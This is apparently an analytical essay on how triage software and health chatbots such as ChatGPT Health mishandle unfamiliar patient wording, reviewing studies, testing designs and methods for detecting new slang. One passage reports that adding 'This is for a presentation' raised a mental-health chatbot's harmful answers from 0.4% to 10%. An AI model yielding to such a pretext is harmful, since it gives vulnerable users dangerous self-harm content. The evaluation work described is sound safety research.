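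These figures show that the model's inputs had changed and that nurses had more alerts to deal with. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The researchers also did not track what happened to Michigan's patients after the hospital paused the alerts. The pause removed some protection, though perhaps not much. According to the review that described TREWS, an independent check of the Epic model found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

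Michigan noticed the problem within weeks because the extra alerts interrupted nurses. If the new disease had instead made the model produce fewer alerts, nurses would have had no interruptions to complain about. Vocabulary shift is dangerous for the same reason, since a patient who reports a "glass chest" and is placed in the minor-wound queue triggers no alert.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

The Michigan alert and the Southampton model worked from hospital records, but a chatbot relies more on patients' own accounts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later.

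The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. Three physicians independently rated the urgency of the 60 resulting vignettes with a letter from A to D. An A meant that the patient could stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms, and a B that an appointment some time in the next few weeks would do. A C meant that the patient needed an appointment within 24–48 hours, and a D that they needed an emergency department immediately. The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, with or without an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and with or without someone else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, each to a single prompt that required the chatbot to choose one of the four letters.

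The headline finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The abstract also gives the rates of correct answers, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, but a reader could easily mistake these for failure rates because they come straight after a reference to "the most dangerous failures". The failure rates were 64.8% for non-urgent cases, all of them over-triage, and 51.6% for emergencies. Some coverage misreported the non-urgent figure. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) says the chatbot told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care, but in most of those cases it advised booking a doctor's appointment, and it sent none to an emergency department.

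The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four vignettes covering two illnesses. The chatbot rated a worsening asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 responses. It rated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, too low in 5 of 32, all from the version with blood results. In its explanations, the chatbot often named the danger and then dismissed it. In the asthma case, for example, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor ventilation, and then pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences.

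When the researchers later tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, all 128 responses were right. One reviewer reasonably concluded that it handles emergencies better than the headline suggests. The reviewer also doubted that 960 responses amounted to 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers. The 52% is best understood as a serious failure on one kind of asthma attack and an occasional one on ketoacidosis, not as the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss an emergency.

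The result for other people's opinions also needs careful interpretation. In some variants, the patient reported false reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, or a false alarm. Among the borderline vignettes, where physicians accepted two adjacent levels, such remarks raised the share of changed ratings from 3.3% (8 of 240 responses) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5. The larger number comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each vignette, which usually gives a higher ratio when some vignettes' ratings shift much more easily than others'.

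The 11.7 measures change in either direction, although the abstract presents it as the effect of relatives and friends who play symptoms down. Only 21 of the 40 changed ratings moved towards less urgent care. Of the 32 ratings that changed after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The study shows that an irrelevant remark can change a borderline rating, but it doesn't show an elevenfold shift towards less urgent care.

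ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. The researchers also ran 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, 16 times each, and the banner never appeared for ten of them. In one vignette, the patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to that vignette, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results and left his words about the pills unchanged.

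Still, the vignettes all used familiar English, with no new slang, new drugs or old words with new meanings, so the study doesn't show how much worse a chatbot does when the words are unfamiliar. It does show that a chatbot can give an unsafe rating even when the words are familiar.

### OpenAI's objection and a partial replication

OpenAI rejected the test, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company told CNBC that the tool is meant for continuing conversations in which users add context and ask further questions, not for a single prompt and response.

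The objection has some force, since a clinician would also want to ask an asthma patient a few questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that results would be worse with real users, because they leave out symptoms that the vignettes state plainly. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, and the researchers replied that none were available.

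Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how far the format mattered. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, and they used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. They tried four combinations of wording and answer format:

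| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable ratings, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

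With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 responses to emergencies (17%), all for the asthma vignette without measurements. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in the same variant (25%). These are the fair figures to compare, although the second sample is very small.

The 50% for free text is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers advised care within 24–48 hours, and typically the same day. For the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two LLMs then converted each answer into a letter. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and disregard its conditions, so they scored this advice as a C. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text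 answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

Free text doesn't always lower the score. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. In the first version of their paper, the team concluded that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability. They withdrew that claim in the current version because the model generates a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the score.

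The study makes it hard to trust any single under-triage rate for a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. A physician who reviewed the study's rewritten cases rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. But the physician was judging only text, and advice such as "Go in if your ketones are high" protects patients only if they own a meter, use it and act on the result.

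Newer models still make the mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These figures can't be compared with the 52% because the cases were different. ChatGPT Health may also have changed since January, when it ran on gpt-5-mini. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says its researchers plan to test updated versions.

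### When members of the public describe the case

Bean and colleagues' randomised study of 1,298 people, mentioned earlier, bears directly on OpenAI's point about conversations because participants could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the illnesses worth considering. Each participant read a scenario and decided what they would do if it happened to them at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

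When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant illness in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group on the course of action but worse on naming a relevant illness, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

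Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message contained only part of what the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant illness in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. So the participants didn't simply follow the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people act on LLM advice regardless of its quality. Perhaps people act on a clear instruction but lose track of one item in a list of possibilities. Either habit would weaken the conditional plans in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study.

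Two participants sent very similar messages about a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The small change of wording may have reversed the advice, but LLMs can also give different answers to identical messages, and one pair of conversations isn't enough to tell which happened. The next section covers experiments that can separate the two explanations by rewording the same case many times.

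The trial is limited because the participants weren't ill, the three models are now old, and the scenarios used no new vocabulary. Participants who read a doctor's description of a symptom also borrow some of the doctor's words, which a real patient who calls the symptom "glass chest" can't do.

What patients should do is open to dispute. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses both this trial and the ChatGPT Health test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He advises patients not to use public LLMs for triage at present. Mount Sinai's release says that the findings are no reason to abandon AI health tools altogether. Bean and colleagues' results support Ranji's advice less than he suggests, at least on the decision to seek care, because people without a chatbot chose no better.

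Patients can't rely on a model's stated confidence to judge whether its advice is right. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. That small gap seems to come from differences in difficulty between vignettes, because within a given vignette its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

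### Injuries on record

None of the work described so far documents a patient harmed because software misread a new expression. Public records of AI incidents are an unreliable guide to such harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, includes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues that involved no patients. Its entry, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), classes the test as an incident on the ground that the system's use has directly or indirectly led to harm.

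Real injuries from misread wording, however, would probably not reach such a list. Suppose one of the 12 "glass chest" patients dies. The death certificate would show a lung injury. The hospital's record might contain the phrase, but if a nurse or a program had converted it to "cut from broken glass", a reviewer would see a minor complaint and a matching low rating. The reviewer would have to know the new meaning to see the mistake, and hardly anyone outside the group that uses the drug would know it in the second week of an outbreak.

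The number of missed patients would not reveal the problem either. The invented service already misses 70 urgent patients in an ordinary week. Twelve more would raise the total to 82, and each case could have gone wrong for some other reason, such as a vague message, a busy nurse or a patient who wrote too late. Even a reviewer who spots the phrase has to judge whether earlier treatment would have saved that particular patient.

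If a chatbot persuades a patient at home to wait, the hospital may never learn that software was involved and would see only someone who arrived late. The conversation would be on the patient's phone and the company's servers, and nobody would have a reason to look for it unless the patient or a relative mentioned it. There could be many such conversations. Mount Sinai cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million people a day using ChatGPT Health, but eWeek reports that access to the tool was still limited, so the figure may include people who asked ordinary ChatGPT health questions.

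## Testing on unfamiliar wording before a system goes live

Michigan learned of a problem with its sepsis alert when nurses complained, after the patients had already changed. A hospital can find some of these problems earlier by testing the system on language it wasn't trained on. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't do this, because its messages come from the same months and patients as the training messages.

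### Train on earlier patients, test on later ones

Developers often shuffle their records and set aside a random fifth for testing. Suppose the invented triage service does this at the end of the second week of the outbreak. Of that week's 30 extra "glass chest" messages, about 24 go into the training set and 6 into the test set. The model learns the new meaning from the 24 and does well on the 6. This result doesn't show how the model would have handled the first of these patients, who wrote in before the service had any such examples to learn from.

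The developer can avoid this by splitting the data by date, training on everything before a chosen date and testing on everything after it. If the date falls just before the outbreak, the training set contains "glass chest" only in messages about broken glass, roughly one a week, and all 30 extra messages are in the test set. Duckworth and colleagues split the Southampton records by date, which let them see their model lose accuracy during the pandemic.

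The developer also has to use only the early records to make every other choice, including the list of complaint categories and the score above which a message counts as urgent. Otherwise, information about later patients leaks into the system. A single split may fall in a quiet period, so it is better to move the split date forward month by month, retrain each time, and look at the worst month as well as the average. Even then, the test covers only the changes that occurred in the records.

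### Remove a known condition

To imitate a new disease, a developer can remove every message about one known condition from the training data and then test the model on that condition. Carbon monoxide poisoning would be a good choice, because the headache and nausea it causes sound like flu. Searching for "carbon monoxide" would miss most of the messages, since few patients with the poisoning know what is wrong with them. The developer has to find the messages through the patients' final diagnoses.

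A low score on the removed condition could mean only that the condition is hard to recognise. To check, the developer trains a second model with half of the carbon monoxide messages included, and tests both models on the other half. The difference in sensitivity shows how much performance drops because the condition is new to the first model. Repeating this with several conditions is worthwhile because some have much more distinctive symptoms than others.

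The removal is complete only for a model trained entirely on the hospital's records, such as one that counts words. A fine-tuned BERT model's original training data probably included text about carbon monoxide, so the model will do better on this test than on a truly new disease.

The developer can also test an old phrase with a new meaning, which removing a condition doesn't imitate. This involves taking real urgent messages about chest tightness and replacing the patients' words for it with a phrase that the training records link to something minor. For example, "Tight chest since last night, can hardly do the stairs" becomes "glass chest since last night, can hardly do the stairs". The original patient's record still shows the correct urgency.

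Heerschap and colleagues tested their two triage tools on rare diseases, which comes fairly close to this, although they withheld nothing from training. They used five cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare clotting disorder, and four of worsening myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles. Each tool rated each case 20 times. The prompted LLM named the clotting disorder as its main diagnosis in 6 of 100 outputs and myasthenia in 45 of 80, while the statistical tool never named either. Yet the two tools did equally well on urgency, with each tool's most common rating matching the reference level in three of the five clotting cases and all four myasthenia cases.

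A system can therefore rate urgency correctly without recognising the disease, which is mildly encouraging for new diseases. This is also a reason to score the urgency rating in these tests rather than the diagnosis. But nine cases are very few, and the LLM's training data probably covered both diseases.

### New and invented terms for LLMs

A hospital can't remove a condition from a commercial LLM's training data, but it can test the model with terms the model can't have learned, either because people coined them after its training cutoff or because the tester made them up. Recent terms are more realistic, but there may be few medical ones, and unlike invented terms, they stop being new when the vendor updates the model.

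An invented term is a fair test only if the rest of the message gives a reader enough context to understand it. Most nurses wouldn't understand "I've got glass chest" without asking a question. The tester should first show the messages to clinicians and keep only those whose urgency the clinicians can judge. Each message also needs a version that states the same facts in ordinary words, so that the tester can compare the system's two ratings. A separate set of messages without enough context can test whether the system asks the patient what the term means or passes the message to a nurse, as it should.

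Real users do invent terms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, a separate program that screens messages for risk did not flag the messages. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly, presumably because it had the explanation, and gave the user crisis contacts.

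### Reword real cases

A rewording test changes the language of a case but not its medical facts. The tester starts with real urgent messages that the system rated correctly, and people who use the slang or dialect being tested rewrite them. Clinicians who haven't seen the originals then rate the rewrites, and the tester discards any whose urgency has changed. Finally, the system rates the originals and the remaining rewrites.

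Testers should have the LLM rate each version of a message several times, because its answer can change even when the wording doesn't. If a model departs from its usual rating in 5% of repeats of the original message and 15% of repeats of the reworded one, the new wording probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of that 15%. Bean and colleagues' study doesn't allow this comparison for its two accounts of a brain bleed, because each participant sent their message only once.

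*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest rewording test of triage advice so far. The test used 1,954 cases drawn from health questions on Reddit, messages from cancer patients, short clinical scenarios and medical exam questions, and reworded versions brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. For each scenario, five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department, and whether they need a test, a referral or some other medical resource.

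Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations on a subset of the scenarios, three for each. The physicians' majority answer to the original version of a case counted as correct for all its versions. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

Two of the four kinds of rewording swapped or removed the patient's gender. The other two changed the tone by adding emphasis ("colourful") or hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" ("uncertain"). Only the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages had changes of tone.

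On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The scoring gave the physicians a small advantage, because each physician's answer counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer. Always giving the more common answer would have scored roughly 84–86%, so both scores are less impressive than they look.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points under the colourful tone. The physicians' accuracy also fell, by about 5 points if we average their detailed results for the two sources that had changes of tone. GPT-4o's fall looks like 11.8 points in the main tables because they compare the tone scores with an average over all four sources.

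Some of the rewordings may have changed the medical meaning, in which case a different answer could be right. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewording. The table shows the average change over the three questions and four rewordings:

| Who answered | Correct on original cases | Change after rewording, where physicians' majority held steady |
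|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The physicians' answers stay steady in this table largely because the researchers chose cases where they did. The models' losses are more informative, because they show that some models changed their answers when a panel of physicians saw no reason to. But a rewording could change the urgency without changing the physicians' yes-or-no answer. If it turned "see someone this week" into "see someone today", they would still answer "yes" to a visit.

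These results may not hold for current systems. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the differences between them are large, so newer models need their own tests. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which were mild. In the example the researchers gave it, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which few patients would write. If adding "really" and "very" can change a model's advice, slang might change it more, but this study didn't test slang.

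*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier dataset from some of the same researchers, used a small Llama model to add stronger language to patients' messages, including exclamations such as "wow". When the patient's gender or the style of the message changed, the LLMs tested, which included GPT-4, changed their recommendations more than the human raters did. But the 36 raters were medical students, and they often disagreed with one another.

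In the same dataset, the student raters recommended more care at home and fewer tests when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. The models' decisions did not shift in the same way. The summaries may have left out or played down important facts. A hospital that plans to show nurses a machine-written summary of each message should therefore test the nurses on the summaries too.

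Most rewording tests compare one altered version with the original, so they can't show how much change a system tolerates. For *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write 3,600 sets of three patient stories. The stories in each set describe the same symptoms with different levels of clutter. In one cluttered version, a patient with irritated skin digresses into a memory of childhood sunburn. The benchmark tests diagnosis, and the cluttered versions are also longer, but a hospital could use the same design to test urgency ratings. It could replace one familiar term in a message, then two, then all of them, and record when the urgency rating drops.

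### Unnecessary care and missed emergencies

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in about half of its responses to emergencies. The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. If a model told someone with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow, *Sense and Sensitivity* would count the advice as correct because it recommends a visit. Ramaswamy and colleagues would count it as under-triage because they assessed how soon the patient should be seen.

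When ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases, it mostly advised patients to book a doctor's appointment. The two studies are therefore consistent with models that tend to recommend an appointment, which is too much care for a mild complaint and too little for an emergency. A hospital that measures only unnecessary visits could conclude that its system is overcautious and adjust it to recommend less care, which would make it miss more emergencies.

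### Age, dialect and first language

A system can have good average sensitivity and still work badly for one group, so the tester should report sensitivity separately by age, dialect and first language. This requires enough urgent messages from each group, and the records often don't include a patient's dialect or first language. A hospital may therefore need to recruit people to write or reword test messages. Translating standard English into another language and back is a poor substitute, because it doesn't produce the literal translations and borrowed idioms that second-language speakers use.

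The evidence on language comes mostly from tests of medical knowledge. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. Among other things, it measured how often a model responded that it was unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. On this measure, all the models scored lowest in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the languages with the least training text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 84% in these four languages. Phi-4-mini, a small model, fell from 91% to 24.5%.

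A safeguard that sends uncertain cases to a nurse may therefore work less well for speakers of these languages. But the questions came from professionally translated health information, so they can't show what happens when a Somali speaker describes chest pain in her own words, whether in Somali or English.

### What newer patient-facing tests contain

Three recent published benchmarks deal with advice or messages from patients and count under-triage separately. None sets out to include new expressions, so a hospital that uses one would probably still need its own tests of unfamiliar wording.

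Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested models on real messages from a medical question site, which contain patients' informal language. The models sorted 300 messages into self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24–48 hours, or emergency care. None of the four best LLM set-ups rated any message two or more levels too low (severe under-triage).

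GPT-4o-mini rated none of the 26 emergencies two or more levels too low, but it recognised only 16 of them. It must therefore have rated the other 10 one level too low, as patients who should see a clinician within 24–48 hours. That is too slow for the chest pain and breathing trouble that the emergency category covers. Two researchers set the correct answers by revising another LLM's labels, and no clinician settled the difficult cases.

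The choice of messages also matters. Emergencies are rare on such sites, so Zhou and Li searched for emergency keywords in patients' messages and for phrases such as advice to go to hospital in doctors' replies. This method is sensible, but it favours emergencies that patients describe in familiar words. A patient who wrote "glass chest" would have entered the emergency group only if the doctor's reply contained one of those phrases.

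In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) used GPT-5.5 to rebuild 500 cases from real consultations and patients' messages, and revealed each case in up to three steps. They acknowledge that the wording may be cleaner than real patients'. The test still suits unfamiliar wording in one way, because asking for more information can be the correct response. Eleven models asked in only 19.0% of the responses where they should have. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. More often, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment without asking.

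The same instruction shows why a hospital needs to count missed emergencies separately. It raised Gemini Flash Lite's overall accuracy from 51.3% to 60.2%, but the model then failed to recommend urgent care in 10 of 51 urgent cases (19.6%), up from 3 (5.9%). A hospital choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the version that missed more urgent cases.

Heerschap and colleagues had far more cases, but the text came from clinicians' notes. A clinician may well have replaced "glass chest" with "chest tightness" before the text reached the software. In a smaller part of the study, an LLM played the patient for the prompted LLM and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, which is unusually certain for someone who is ill. The prompted LLM gave a less urgent rating to 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had put at level 1, nearly always by one level. However, the nurses had seen the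 patients and their vital signs, and the tools had access to neither.

### Whether test results predict real use

Stamatis and colleagues are among the few who have compared how the same system does on published tests and in real use. They report that Ash failed far more often on the tests than in real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so their interpretation deserves some extra scrutiny.

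How safe the chatbot Ash appeared depended heavily on which test the researchers used. On one test, it gave direct answers to 11.27% of questions related to suicide, and the abstract includes these answers in the failure rate. But the questions ranged from dangerous to harmless, and Ash answered almost none of the most dangerous ones directly. One question asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer to that is a good one. On another test, which asked for harmful advice, Ash gave harmful responses to 0.4% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, rising to 10% after the tester added "This is for a presentation". On the two remaining tests, nearly every response was safe.

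In the 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three in which a user was at risk of self-harm and received no crisis contacts. In one, the user had written only "SH", an abbreviation for self-harm, in the last message. The researchers found no such failures for suicide risk.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. The tests used the chatbot alone, while real users also had the screening program. The tests mostly measured whether the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, while the study of real use measured whether a user at risk received crisis contacts. The three failures in real use were 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, but that share is low partly because most real conversations involve no risk. They were 0.38% of the 800 conversations that an LLM had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm.

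The true number of failures could be higher, and the researchers rightly call their figure a lower bound. Psychologists read only conversations that the LLM had flagged and the screening program had not. If a user described self-harm in slang that neither system recognised, nobody read the conversation, so the count would miss many of the cases most relevant to vocabulary shift.

We therefore can't tell from this study how well simulated tests predict real failure rates. But its real conversations did contain language that a test writer might not think of, such as the private code. Before a triage system goes live, a hospital can run it silently on incoming messages while nurses continue to triage them. Clinicians should then check a random sample of the messages that the system rated as non-urgent, including ones that no other software flagged.

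### How many emergencies are enough

Suppose a system catches all 60 emergencies in a test. It would be wrong to conclude that it never misses one. If its true miss rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

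$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that misses one emergency in 20 still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test of 60 emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 475 in total if the system misses one.

Zhou and Li found no severe under-triage among 26 emergencies, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. Their 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0% can't be an accurate measure of the uncertainty. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own results, which contained no severe under-triage, so no new sample could contain any either. They do warn that 26 cases are too few to guarantee safety.

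Revealing a serious failure takes far fewer cases than ruling out a rare one. In the second week of the invented outbreak, the system misses 12 of the 20 urgent "glass chest" patients. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 36% to 81%, but even the lower end is far above the usual 10%. A tester who wrote 20 good messages with an unfamiliar phrase would have found the problem.

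The rule counts separate cases, so running one case 20 times counts as one. Rewording a case 20 times gives more information about wording but not about other illnesses. The rule also applies to each group separately. If only 6 of the 60 emergencies came from second-language speakers, the system could catch all 6 and still have a miss rate of up to 39% for that group. If all 300 emergencies in a larger test used familiar words, the result doesn't measure how many patients the system would miss when the words are new.

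## Detecting new words and new meanings in incoming complaints

Testers can make up unfamiliar phrases before launch, but they can't know which ones patients will start to use next year, so the service also has to monitor incoming messages after launch. It can do this without waiting for diagnoses or expert ratings, and so can raise an alarm while the first patients are still ill. The simplest method takes a few lines of code and would find a new word such as "unalive", but detecting familiar words used in a new way, such as "glass chest", takes more elaborate methods.

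### Words that have never appeared before

An analyst keeps a list of every word in the service's past messages and checks each week's new messages for words that aren't on it. The overall share of new words can reveal a large change, such as the arrival of many patients who write in a second language, but the analyst needs to look at the words themselves to find a single piece of slang. If the invented service's 7,000 weekly complaints average seven words each, a new word that appears 20 times adds only 0.04 percentage points to the share.

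Incoming complaints always contain plenty of new words. In 8,793 comments from hearing-aid users, *Real-life and real-time hearing aid experiences* counted 6,245 different words, 44% of which occurred only once. Those single occurrences made up about 2% of all the words in the comments, which is also a rough estimate of the chance that the next word would be new. A triage service with years of records would have a lower rate, but even at 0.2%, the invented service would receive about 100 new words a week, most of them probably typing errors and names.

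Walsh, Hamby and Lowery St. John (2014), in *Identifying Clusters of Rare and Novel Words in Emergency Department Chief Complaints*, narrowed the search by also considering how close together in time the visits were. Unlike most typing errors, slang often turns up in four different patients' messages in one week.

The analyst has to count whole words, not a language model's tokens. The method takes very little computation, but it cannot find a new phrase made of familiar words, such as "glass chest".

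### Counting phrases against the past

After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, health department staff read complaints from a few emergency departments and noticed more mentions of the familiar words "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen". The storm had closed clinics, so patients were coming to hospital for routine treatment. *Detecting Unanticipated Increases in Emergency Department Chief Complaint Keywords* (2014) describes how the department automated the search by comparing every word's frequency on a given day with its average over an earlier period. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (Aronis, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions a variant that compares eight-hour blocks with the previous 30 days and gives the unusual terms to a person to investigate.

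Counting single words still isn't enough to detect "glass chest", so the invented service has to count pairs of words too. Suppose 350 of its complaints mention "chest" in a normal week. That number would vary by about 19 in either direction by chance, so six extra mentions would be undetectable and even 30 would hardly stand out.

It expects "glass chest" about once a week. If uses are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more is

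$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!} \approx 0.0006$$

That looks like overwhelming evidence, but the service is checking thousands of other phrases in the same week. Suppose it checks 20,000 and, for simplicity, expects each of them once. Then an alarm at six uses would go off for about 12 phrases a week by chance alone:

| Uses in a week that trigger an alarm | Chance for one phrase | Expected false alarms a week, 20,000 phrases |
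|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0006 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.00008 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of phrases. Each phrase then needs a probability below 0.0000025 to raise an alarm, which takes nine uses. "Glass chest" appears only six times in the first week of the outbreak, so the alarm comes in the second week.

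The service can shorten the delay by counting the past seven days' uses daily instead of weekly. If the second week's uses are spread evenly, at just over four a day, the count passes nine on the first or second day of that week. Daily checks cause a few more false alarms because they involve more tests.

It isn't obvious that the service should apply the correction. Twelve false alarms a week is fewer than two a day, and a nurse could dismiss many of them in a minute, while a missed phrase can mean a dozen emergencies rated too low. But a threshold of six looks attractive here partly because we already know the answer. The table also counts only false alarms that arise by chance. Icy pavements, a school sports day or one nurse's new abbreviation could cause more, by making a phrase more common for real but uninteresting reasons.

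Some researchers have tried to avoid testing each word by measuring how much the whole vocabulary has changed. Aamer, Ofoghi and Verspoor (2016), in *Syndromic Surveillance through Measuring Lexical Shift in Emergency Department Chief Complaint Texts*, did this with 314,630 complaints from two Melbourne hospitals. They compared the word frequencies in one period, P, with those in the next, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

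$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up the differences between two sets of frequencies. D is 0 when every word is equally common in both periods. With seven-day windows that moved forward a day at a time, the least sensitive of three alarm rules went off for 2.4% of windows and the most sensitive for 13.3%. The researchers warned that staff would stop trusting the alarms if they went off frequently.

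It's also impossible to tell from a single number which word changed or which illness caused the change, and six uses of "glass chest" would barely affect the total. To link the alarms to particular illnesses, the researchers had to pick out each illness's typical words beforehand, which nobody can do for a new disease.

### Outcomes, places and age groups

The service can raise an alarm sooner if it uses patients' outcomes as well as the text. In the invented case, suppose four of the first week's six "glass chest" patients turn out to be urgent. If one in ten uses of a phrase is normally urgent, the chance of at least four urgent patients in six is about 0.0013. A rule that required at least six uses and at least four urgent patients would cut the chance alarms from 12 a week to about one a year, and "glass chest" would meet it in the first week. This works only if the outcomes arrive in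 time, and the patients the system rated too low may be the last to reach a doctor.

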